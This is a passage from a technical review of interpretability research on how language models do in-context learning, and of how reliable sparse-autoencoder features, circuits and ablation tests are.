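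The remainder is useful because it shows how much of a score the proposed account leaves out. But the method can find only properties that the researcher has thought of and can vary separately. It would work well for testing whether "aunt or uncle" or "opposite" matters to a head, but much less well for discovering the rhyming head.

A singular value decomposition of a head's combined query-key matrix may reveal candidate directions without anyone naming a property first. It gives pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and the score is a weighted sum over these pairs. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) showed in a toy model that training can align such pairs with the features a head matches, and proved that this happens under certain conditions. They couldn't observe the true features in GPT-2 and Pythia, so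 they tested the prediction that only a few pairs should matter for a given score, and the results were consistent with it.

This approach needs no training and uses the model's own weights. But singular vectors are orthogonal to one another, and a head has no more pairs of them than its width, so a head with more matches than that can't have a separate pair for each. Someone still has to work out what each direction means.

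## Tasks that a fixed dictionary may describe badly

An SAE learns its dictionary once, from ordinary text, and then uses the same directions for every prompt. This works best for a task like antonyms, which is common enough in that text to get its own feature. But a prompt can also require the model to add a particular number to each input, or assign "apple" a position on an invented map, and the dictionary may have no feature for either.

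### A number set by the examples

In the prompt "5→8#12→15#40→", each example adds 3, so the correct completion is 43. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied prompts like this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with inputs from 1 to 100 and an added number k from 1 to 30. The model can infer k only from the examples. With five examples, it answered 87% of the queries correctly.

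Hu and colleagues looked for heads whose average outputs make the model add k in a prompt without examples. They gave each of the 1,024 heads a weight between 0 and 1 and trained all the weights together, whereas Todd and colleagues had scored heads one at a time. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, and only 33 heads ended up with a weight above 0.2. Adding the sum of their outputs gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the top 33 heads in the older ranking.

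Many of the 33 heads seem to supply what all these prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a number. When Hu and colleagues kept the information about k in only three heads and gave the other 30 their average output over all values of k, accuracy was still 79%. In ordinary prompts with five examples, mean-ablating the three heads lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Ablating three of the other 30 instead almost never lowered it noticeably. The remaining 43% accuracy suggests that other heads can also pass on k.

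Each head has 30 average outputs, one for each k. Using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which vectors vary most, the researchers found that six directions account for 97% of the variation. When they kept only these six dimensions in each head, accuracy was 76%. Within these dimensions, they found directions along which the output varies with k as a sine wave, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The first four waves have the same values for 7, 17 and 27, so they can carry the units digit. The two slower waves carry the rough size of k. When the researchers kept only the four faster waves in the strongest head, the model usually got the units digit right even if the whole answer was wrong.

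The information about k comes mainly from the answers in the examples. When the examples in a prompt used different values of k, the signal from each answer pointed toward that example's own difference, y − x. The model must therefore have compared each input with its answer before these heads read the signal, much as task-detection features are already active on "cold" and "small".

The five signals also depend on one another. Hu and colleagues measured how strongly each answer indicated the right k and correlated these strengths between positions. In the strongest head, the negative correlations among the ten pairs added up to −2.01 on average, and the positive ones to 0.27. If the five signals vary equally, the variance of their total is 5 + 2 × (−1.74) = 1.52 times that of one signal, compared with 5 times if they were independent. The researchers call this self-correction because they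 think later examples compensate for errors in earlier ones. Self-correction is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that the examples' contributions roughly add up, because terms in a sum can depend on one another. But the correlations don't show that later answers respond to earlier errors. Patching an error into the first answer and measuring the later signals would test this.

Two smaller Llama models gave similar results, but Qwen-2.5-7B's matched less closely. Its best three heads reached only 29% accuracy, compared with 91% when the model was given examples, and only one of them had clear periodic patterns. Hu and colleagues suspect the cause is that Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats each number below 100 as one token.

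### Cutting a circle into features

The two waves with period 10 place the units digit on a circle, with digit d at an angle of 36° × d. Feature strengths in an SAE can't be negative, so a dictionary needs several directions to cover the circle. Four directions (up, down, left and right) can reproduce every digit's point exactly, with one or two features active at a time. For a circle of radius 1, the strengths add up to 1.26 on average. Ten directions, one for each digit, also reproduce every point exactly, but with a total strength of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower with ten features than with four.

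*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) showed this effect on a toy circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided the circle into arcs, one per feature, and narrower arcs slightly reduced the loss. An SAE might add arcs instead of learning rarer features, because each extra arc uses a dictionary entry.

Something similar may happen with real arithmetic. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B on prompts such as "36 + 62 =". Its learned sparse attention units picked out the numbers using many unrelated rules of thumb, and SAE features used very similar ones. Either the model really uses many rules, or both methods cut a few smooth quantities into pieces. Earlier work supports the first explanation because it found such rules in individual neurons, which nobody had trained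 to be sparse.

The best defense of dictionaries is that researchers can recombine the separate features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) extends the definition of a feature to several dimensions, for cases that don't reduce to separate one-dimensional features. A unit circle is one such case, because a point with a horizontal coordinate of 1 must have a vertical coordinate of 0. The study used SAEs to find circles for the days of the week and the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to add days to a weekday or months to a month. A group of ten digit features could form a circle in the same way.

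Finding the right group of features is harder when nobody knows what to look for. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) warns that an SAE can have a low reconstruction error without representing a curve coherently, and that looking for correlated feature directions may not be enough to find the group. The directions can also change with context. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found that many directions for a digit depend on other digits, such as the next higher one. It related the directions in different contexts by a rotation, and a fixed group of features would not include that rotation.

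Tang and colleagues proved for their regression model that the tasks determine the subspace but not the axes within it. An SAE that finds the correct subspace may therefore still choose the wrong features, because it selects axes for sparsity and these may not match the way the model uses the subspace.

Researchers could test whether a group of features preserves the quantity by leaving out some values of k. For example, they could fit the six waves without any prompts for k = 17, calculate the vector for 17 from the fit, and add it to a prompt without examples. They could then try to build an "add 17" vector from SAE features, using only what those features do for other values. If both vectors work, the dictionary has kept the quantity, though split across features. If only the vector from the waves works, the features are closer to a list of separate cases. Hu and colleagues left out five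 values of k when they chose the heads, but they still built the vectors from average outputs on prompts with those values.

### Words on an invented map

Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) gave familiar words new relations to one another by placing unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a grid or ring. For a grid, the prompt was a random walk, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before, and the model had to continue with a valid neighbour. For a ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours.

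The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B. At each point in the prompt, the researchers averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid or ring. For one ring, the averages for "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching the words' positions on the ring.

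To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ_ij A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

h_i is the average vector for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. Suppose four words form a ring and their vectors lie at the corners of a square with sides of length √2. If the corners follow the order of the ring, each of the four links has a squared length of 2, so the total is 8 (counting each link once). If two adjacent words swap places, two links become diagonals with a squared length of 4, and the total rises to 12. Identical vectors for all the words would give an energy of zero, but the plots and a check with standardised vectors ruled this out.

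The change happened at longer context lengths for larger grids. Accuracy, measured as the total probability given to valid neighbours, rose slowly at first and then much faster, and this turning point followed a power law in grid size. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the faster rise. For a grid of 16 words, the published plots compare 400 tokens of context with 1,400.

Words can keep their ordinary meanings in a model's representations even when the prompt gives them new relationships. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the usual weekly circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new ring, so the main directions in a representation may not be the ones that matter for the task.

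### Whether the map does any work

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* disputes that the model needs the map to predict the next word. Every word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk is a neighbour of "apple", so an induction head can produce a valid step by copying one of those words. Ablating the heads in the induction circuits made performance substantially worse.

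Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it. In their simplest version, the model answers correctly whenever the current word has appeared before. For a 25-word grid, this predicts 87% accuracy after only 50 words, but the model's accuracy didn't follow this kind of curve. That result rules out only perfect copying. A real induction head may attend weakly to a single match among hundreds of tokens and much more strongly once there are several matches, so its accuracy could rise later.

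The challenge also proposes a simpler origin for the geometry, with previous-token heads as one candidate. These heads add information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Suppose six words on a ring start with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each then gains half of each neighbour's original vector. The dot product becomes 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart, and 0 for opposite words. This is enough to produce a ring without the model inferring that the words form one.

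Other results are harder to explain by literal copying:

- *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used a hidden 4×4 grid in which each place produced one of four words at random. The study then tested pairs of words that had never occurred together in the walk but came from neighbouring places. It concludes that the model had learned the hidden grid.
- *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. The model's accuracy fitted a formula in which the complexity of each graph mattered, whereas heads that only count transitions should be indifferent to it.

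Fuzzy induction might still explain the first result. Words from the same hidden place have similar neighbours, so mixing each word's neighbours into its vector would make the vectors of these words similar. A head could then match one word with another. In that case, the geometry and the induction circuit would be parts of the same mechanism.

Replication results are more consistent about the geometry than about its use. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models generally form the map, although it later degrades for some combinations of model and graph. They often couldn't use it flexibly. How researchers average the vectors also affects when a map appears in the plots. jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, got more stable plots by averaging the vectors from the last four occurrences of each word.

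If neighbour mixing is right, a fixed dictionary may describe these tasks better than expected. It has no feature for "next to 'sand' on this map", but it may have one for "the previous word was 'sand'", like the "token after 'Mary'" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A new map would then be described by a new combination of existing features.

To test this, researchers could exchange the "previous word" features of two words throughout the walk and see whether the geometry and the predicted neighbours change accordingly. They should also exchange the part of each vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If this second exchange changes the predictions more than the first, the dictionary fails to capture the geometry. In a separate test, they could erase the geometry while holding the attention patterns of the induction heads fixed. If the model still predicts valid neighbours, it needs the geometry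 only to decide where to attend, if at all.

### Features that change along the text

As a walk gets longer, the vector for "apple" changes with it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAEs are badly suited to such changes because their training treats every position separately. The loss is a sum over positions. Minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths under a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing the data) of the form

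P(z_1, …, z_T) ∝ Π_t exp(−λ R(z_t))

where z_t contains the feature strengths at position t and R is the sparsity penalty. Probabilities multiply like this when events are independent. The prior therefore assumes that a feature active at one position is no more likely to be active at the next, and that the typical number of active features is the same throughout a text.

Neither assumption fits language models. Lubana and colleagues found that activations varied in more dimensions at later positions, and that the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. If an SAE can use too few features for the number of dimensions in a region, even neighbouring points on a smooth surface will activate different sets of features, as with the arcs on the toy circle.

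The assumption still allows a feature to persist across positions, because an SAE applies the same encoder at each one. A feature for French text, for example, can stay active throughout a French passage. The loss neither favors nor prevents this consistency.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts that share one dictionary D:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t

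An attention layer computes the predictable part, z_p, from earlier positions. A standard SAE step then describes the remainder, the novel part z_n, with a few active features. Only the novel part has to be sparse. On web text, the method's normalised reconstruction error in Gemma-2 2B was 0.139, the same as for the best standard SAE, so its advantage must come from what the two parts represent.

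In stories, the predictable part was similar for tokens from the same event and different across events, while SAE features mostly grouped tokens by word. The predictable part also did better on sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. In a 500-token random walk on one of Park and colleagues' graphs, only the predictable part clearly recovered the graph. When the researchers replaced the current word's position in the two-dimensional plot with another word's, the predictions changed to match the graph for four of the nine words. The same edit with SAE features worked for none of them.

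The graph result needs a control because the method includes an attention layer. That layer averages over earlier tokens, so it could mix neighbouring words and create a map that the activations didn't contain. Applying the method to activations from the model's first layer, before much context has been added, would show how much of the map the method creates by itself. The edits suggest that the map isn't entirely an artefact, but they worked for fewer than half the words.

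Few-shot prompts pose a further difficulty. At the fifth arrow in a list of antonyms, the earlier pairs make the task predictable but not the new word. Most of the task information could therefore end up in the predictable part, which isn't sparse and so has no short list of features to read. Lubana and colleagues present their method as a first example and didn't tune it much. It also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where they suggest the assumptions of ordinary SAEs may be more suitable.

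Dictionaries can also take account of order while staying sparse. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) divides the features into high-level and low-level groups and adds a loss term that makes the high-level features similar on adjacent tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses this method as a baseline for features learned from whole chunks of text, with a fifth of the baseline's dictionary reserved for the high-level group.

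Adjacent tokens may be the wrong comparison for few-shot prompts, though. Detection features are active on answers and execution features on arrows, so requiring features to stay the same from one token to the next could merge the two into a single feature for "this is a list of opposites". The 2025 paper also reports comparing each token with a random earlier one, which would sometimes pair one arrow with another.

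A fair comparison would train all three methods on the same activations and match their reconstruction error. It would then replace the model's activations with each reconstruction in prompts with one to sixteen examples. If the assumption of independence loses information that the model gathers over the prompt, the standard SAE should fall further behind the other two as the number of examples grows. Researchers would also have to remove the task features each method finds at the arrows, since a method could preserve accuracy while spreading the task over hundreds of unlabelled features.

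## How far the feature-level explanations can be trusted

A circuit of readable features can misdescribe what the model does, even for a task like antonyms, which has its own features in Gemma-1 2B. Some problems come from the feature dictionary, and others from the experiments that connect its features to the answer.

### What the features leave out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this error in Gemma-2 2B on prompts for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. They used SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection with about 16,000 features per layer. The unexplained share of the variance ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

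When Li and Subramani removed a feature, they left the error node at its value from the intact run. If the error node also contains task information, the test understates how much the answer depends on that information. Suppose the signal for "opposites" at "cold" has strength 10, with 6 in the features and 4 in the error node. Removing every feature still leaves 4. If a circuit includes the error node, its faithfulness score includes the effect of those 4 units, although nobody can interpret them. The in-context learning circuit in Gemma-1 2B has a faithfulness of about 0.6, which may depend partly on error nodes. Calculating faithfulness with and without them would show how much.

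The SAE's error has to be measured by its effect on the answer, because the variance that the features leave unexplained may be irrelevant to the task. The features could miss half of the variance at a layer and still contain nearly everything about antonyms. In Phi-3, however, the missing part did matter, and the SAE's version of a translation vector lost almost all of the original's effect.

Even a perfect reconstruction would leave out how features combine. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from two features and each equals 0.6. Either feature alone gives 0, but together they give 0.2. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measured such effects in a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Keeping only the largest feature at each neuron in one MLP layer preserved 10% of the full set's performance. A training penalty on interactions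 raised this to 63%, although strong penalties made the reconstruction worse. Recognising "cold" as the opposite of "hot" probably requires such a combination, which a list of active features doesn't describe.

### Another seed, another dictionary

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed and paired up their features. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. Two SAEs shared 42% of their features for an MLP layer in Pythia 160M, and 30% for an MLP layer in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

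Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one SAE. Shared features had better descriptions on average, but many unshared ones were also easy to describe. A readable label therefore doesn't guarantee that the feature would appear again in a second training run.

The more features an explanation uses, the less likely they are to all reappear. If a detection feature and an execution feature each had an independent 30% chance of reappearing, both would reappear only 9% of the time.

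Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, so two given features would both reappear about 56% of the time if they did so independently. Most features were either very stable or very unstable. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5% of runs, were active less often and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing four unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing one stable feature.

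The unstable features also spanned largely the same subspace of activation space in every run, but each SAE divided that subspace along different directions.

The two sets of figures are compatible because they come from different models, layers and dictionary sizes. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and more in ReLU SAEs than in top-k SAEs. But the reassurance applies mainly to ordinary text, because a feature for an uncommon task could have almost no effect on average loss and still determine the answer when that task comes up.

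Kharlapenko and colleagues trained one SAE for each site in Gemma-1 2B, so their results can't show whether antonym feature 11050 would appear again with another seed. They did find similar execution features in Gemma-2 2B, which suggests that this kind of feature isn't specific to one dictionary. Agreement between the dictionaries in Gemma Scope would not be independent evidence, because every SAE in that collection started from the same seed, according to Paulo and Belrose.

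### Random baselines

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies of them with random weights. A language model then described a sample of the features and used each description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new texts. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell to near chance.

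A transformer with random weights hasn't learned anything, but it still passes on information about which word it has read, and an SAE can turn this into readable features for single words. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. This variety increased in later layers of trained models, while in random models the features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A random model could therefore produce a feature that detects the word "journalist", but it is much less likely to produce the antonym detection feature, which is active on many unrelated words.

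Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed the feature directions or the encoder at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. These restricted SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
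|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third kind of restriction still lets each direction hold a great deal of learned information, so completely fixed directions are the better control. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows a learned component of length up to 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). That is large, since two random directions in Gemma-2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02.

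The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them very common. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found a rare task feature.

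Task vector cleaning needs a similar control, because its search might also succeed with random directions. Running it on an SAE with fixed random directions would test this. If 5 to 15 of those directions produced antonyms equally well, the steering results would not support the learned features. The antonym execution feature's activity in ordinary text would still support it, because cleaning didn't select for that activity.

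### Known and unknown concepts

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), tests whether a method can find where a model represents a given variable. The test swaps the proposed part of the activation between prompts and checks whether the answer changes as expected. SAE features did no better than simply using the activation's ordinary coordinates. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to learn the relevant subspace.

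*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods brought substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. Part of the limitation may therefore come from relying on straight directions, whether they are learned with or without labels. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) had earlier found SAE features with clear meanings in small models, but intervening on those features didn't have the intended effects.

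Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results with SAEs in 2025. For example, a linear probe (a direction fitted to labelled examples) detected harmful requests better than SAE features did, and the team made SAE research a lower priority.

In a reply the same year, Peng and colleagues argued that these tests use SAEs for the wrong purpose. If researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples, they can fit a direction to it. SAEs should be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label.

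Research on in-context learning fits this division quite well. Getting a model to produce opposites doesn't require a dictionary, since a plain task vector can do it, but a circuit search found the detection features without anyone labelling the answers as places where a task had just been completed. In GPT-2 Small, features suggested that one induction head needed a longer match than another, and Kissane and colleagues then confirmed this on random tokens without using the SAE. That is the most convincing use of features for discovery, because the final evidence doesn't depend on the dictionary. Without such a test, a discovery is still open to the objection that even random transformers yield features with good descriptions.

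### When two ablations disagree

Connecting a feature to an attention head introduces another choice, which is what to put in place of the head's output. In one informal experiment on Gemma-2 2B, the experimenter trained an SAE on layer 12 and chose the feature that responded most to repeated token sequences. The next step was to ablate heads in that layer one at a time and see how the feature's activation changed:

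| Head | Set to zero | Set to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |

Zero ablation identifies head 3 as the source of the feature, while mean ablation doesn't identify any head. The experimenter had drafted a description of a circuit with one head and one feature before trying mean ablation.

The experimenter attributed the difference to the zeros, since the model never encounters a head with no output during training. But the means came from the same kind of repeated sequence, which could also explain the difference. Suppose head 3 adds 5 units to the feature on every such prompt, give or take 0.5. Setting its output to zero removes all 5 units, while replacing it with the mean keeps them and removes only the variation. Averaging over ordinary text would avoid most of this problem.

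This was a single feature at one layer. Removing head 6 reduced another feature in the same SAE by about 30% under both methods. The two methods also agreed more in larger tests. Li and Subramani repeated their circuit ablations with both methods in five models, and the accuracy losses correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP layers and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. These ablations removed many components at once, though, so they are weaker evidence about whether one particular head drives one feature.

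### One task, several circuits

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, consisting of the highest-ranked 10% of units. They then kept the units that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits. Consistency is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to this common set. Specificity is the extra accuracy a task loses when the researchers remove its own common set instead of another task's. In Gemma-2 2B the averages were:

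| Units | Consistency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | over 90% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent largely because every task needs the same MLP layers. Features are about as specific as neurons and slightly more consistent, and their common sets were about a tenth as large (226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons). The smaller set is an advantage, but most of the features that matter on one antonym prompt might not matter on the next.

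The features that recur may also be the wrong ones to study. In one task, the model fills in the missing name in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Removing the 256 features common to these prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own most important features made the right name over 100,000 times less likely. The researchers concluded that the common features represent the sentence template. Similarly, features that recur in antonym prompts might represent only the format, a list of pairs with arrows. At least one test suggests that the circuits in Gemma-1 2B represent more than this. Removing a circuit's most important nodes mainly harmed that circuit's own task, whereas removing features for the list format should have harmed every task.

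Different circuits can represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a token from an earlier sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but each also worked on the prompts used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

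They also found that a looser test, which keeps all the outgoing connections of the chosen components instead of only the selected ones, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The faithfulness of the in-context learning circuit was also measured by keeping whole nodes, so it doesn't test the connection between detection and execution features. The evidence for that connection comes from removing detection features and observing the effect on execution features.

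The opposite mistake is to assume that a single circuit contains only one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found on the mixture had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture therefore contained two mechanisms, and its high faithfulness did not reveal this.

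Rai and colleagues then tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task, such as active sentences, worked on another, such as passive sentences. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits worked in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. All nine pairs for induction-style copying worked in both directions, so the evidence for a single mechanism is strongest for literal induction. The corresponding experiment for antonyms would be to find a circuit on prompts with arrows and test it on sentences such as "The opposite of hot is cold", then do the reverse.

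### Heads that take over

When a researcher removes one head, others may make up for the loss. Suppose a head normally adds 2.0 to the logit of "slow", and later heads add 1.4 more than usual when it is missing. The logit then falls by only 0.6. Researchers can measure the head's normal contribution of 2.0 by holding the other heads at their usual outputs when they remove it. If they let the other heads respond, they measure the 0.6 that the model loses without it.

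These invented numbers match the case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. The induction heads that Singh and colleagues trained also compensated for one another when some were removed, and the heads behind the "Aunt Sally" prediction in Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do the same.

Some apparent compensation for a removed head requires no backup heads. Transformers rescale the residual stream before reading it, roughly dividing it by its length. Suppose one head contributes a vector of length 6 and everything else contributes a vector of length 8 at right angles to it, for a total length of 10. If the other components push toward "slow" with strength 4, this becomes 0.4 after rescaling. Without the head, the total length is 8 and the push becomes 0.5. Removing the head therefore gives the other components 25% more influence, even though their outputs are unchanged.

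Redundancy also helps explain why different searches find different circuits. If either of two routes is enough, an algorithm that prunes connections one by one can drop the first route it tests and must then keep the second. Makou and colleagues suggest that small differences in token frequency can determine which route the algorithm keeps.

Features can replace one another too, as the competing task features in Gemma-1 2B partly did. Suppose removing one feature lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing another lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 25. The individual effects would then understate how much the two features matter together. Researchers should therefore remove candidate features together as well as separately.

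### Checking a claim about one feature

Take the claim that feature F detects the antonym task. It implies that F becomes active when the text completes a pair of opposites, and that the model uses this signal to answer the next query. A good test would include these steps:

1. **Held-out prompts.** Choose F on one set of word pairs and test it on pairs with none of the same words. Include mismatches such as "big → cold". If F is just as active on "cold" there as in "hot → cold", it detects a word that often appears in contrasts, not a relation between two words.
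2. **Other formats.** Try full sentences, multiple-choice questions and another language. Function vectors for antonyms were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so success with arrows may not carry over.
3. **Matched random directions.** Remove other features that are active about as often and as strongly on the same tokens. Then repeat the search for F in an SAE whose directions are fixed at random values.
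4. **Several dictionaries.** Train at least three SAEs with different seeds. Look for a close match to F in each, or for a small group of features that together reproduce its direction, and repeat the removal with those.
5. **Two kinds of ablation.** Set F to zero, then to its mean over many tasks. Do the same for any head that supposedly activates F, once with the other heads frozen and once with them free to respond.
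6. **A plain task vector.** Average the activations on answers in antonym prompts, and subtract the average for prompts with mismatched pairs. Remove this direction from the answers and compare the damage.

Suppose the results on held-out prompts are as follows (all invented):

| Removed from the answers | Antonym accuracy | Translation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| F, set to zero | 62% | 79% |
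| F, set to its mean over many tasks | 64% | 79% |
| Matched features | 78% | 78% |
| Plain task vector | 35% | 76% |

F passes the ablation and specificity tests. Removing it lowers the antonym score by 16 to 18 points, compared with 2 for the matched features, and hardly affects translation. But removing the plain vector lowers the antonym score by 45 points, so F carries only part of the information that the answers provide about the task. It would be more accurate to say that F contributes to detecting antonyms. If F were inactive on "The opposite of hot is cold", the claim would have to be limited to lists of pairs.
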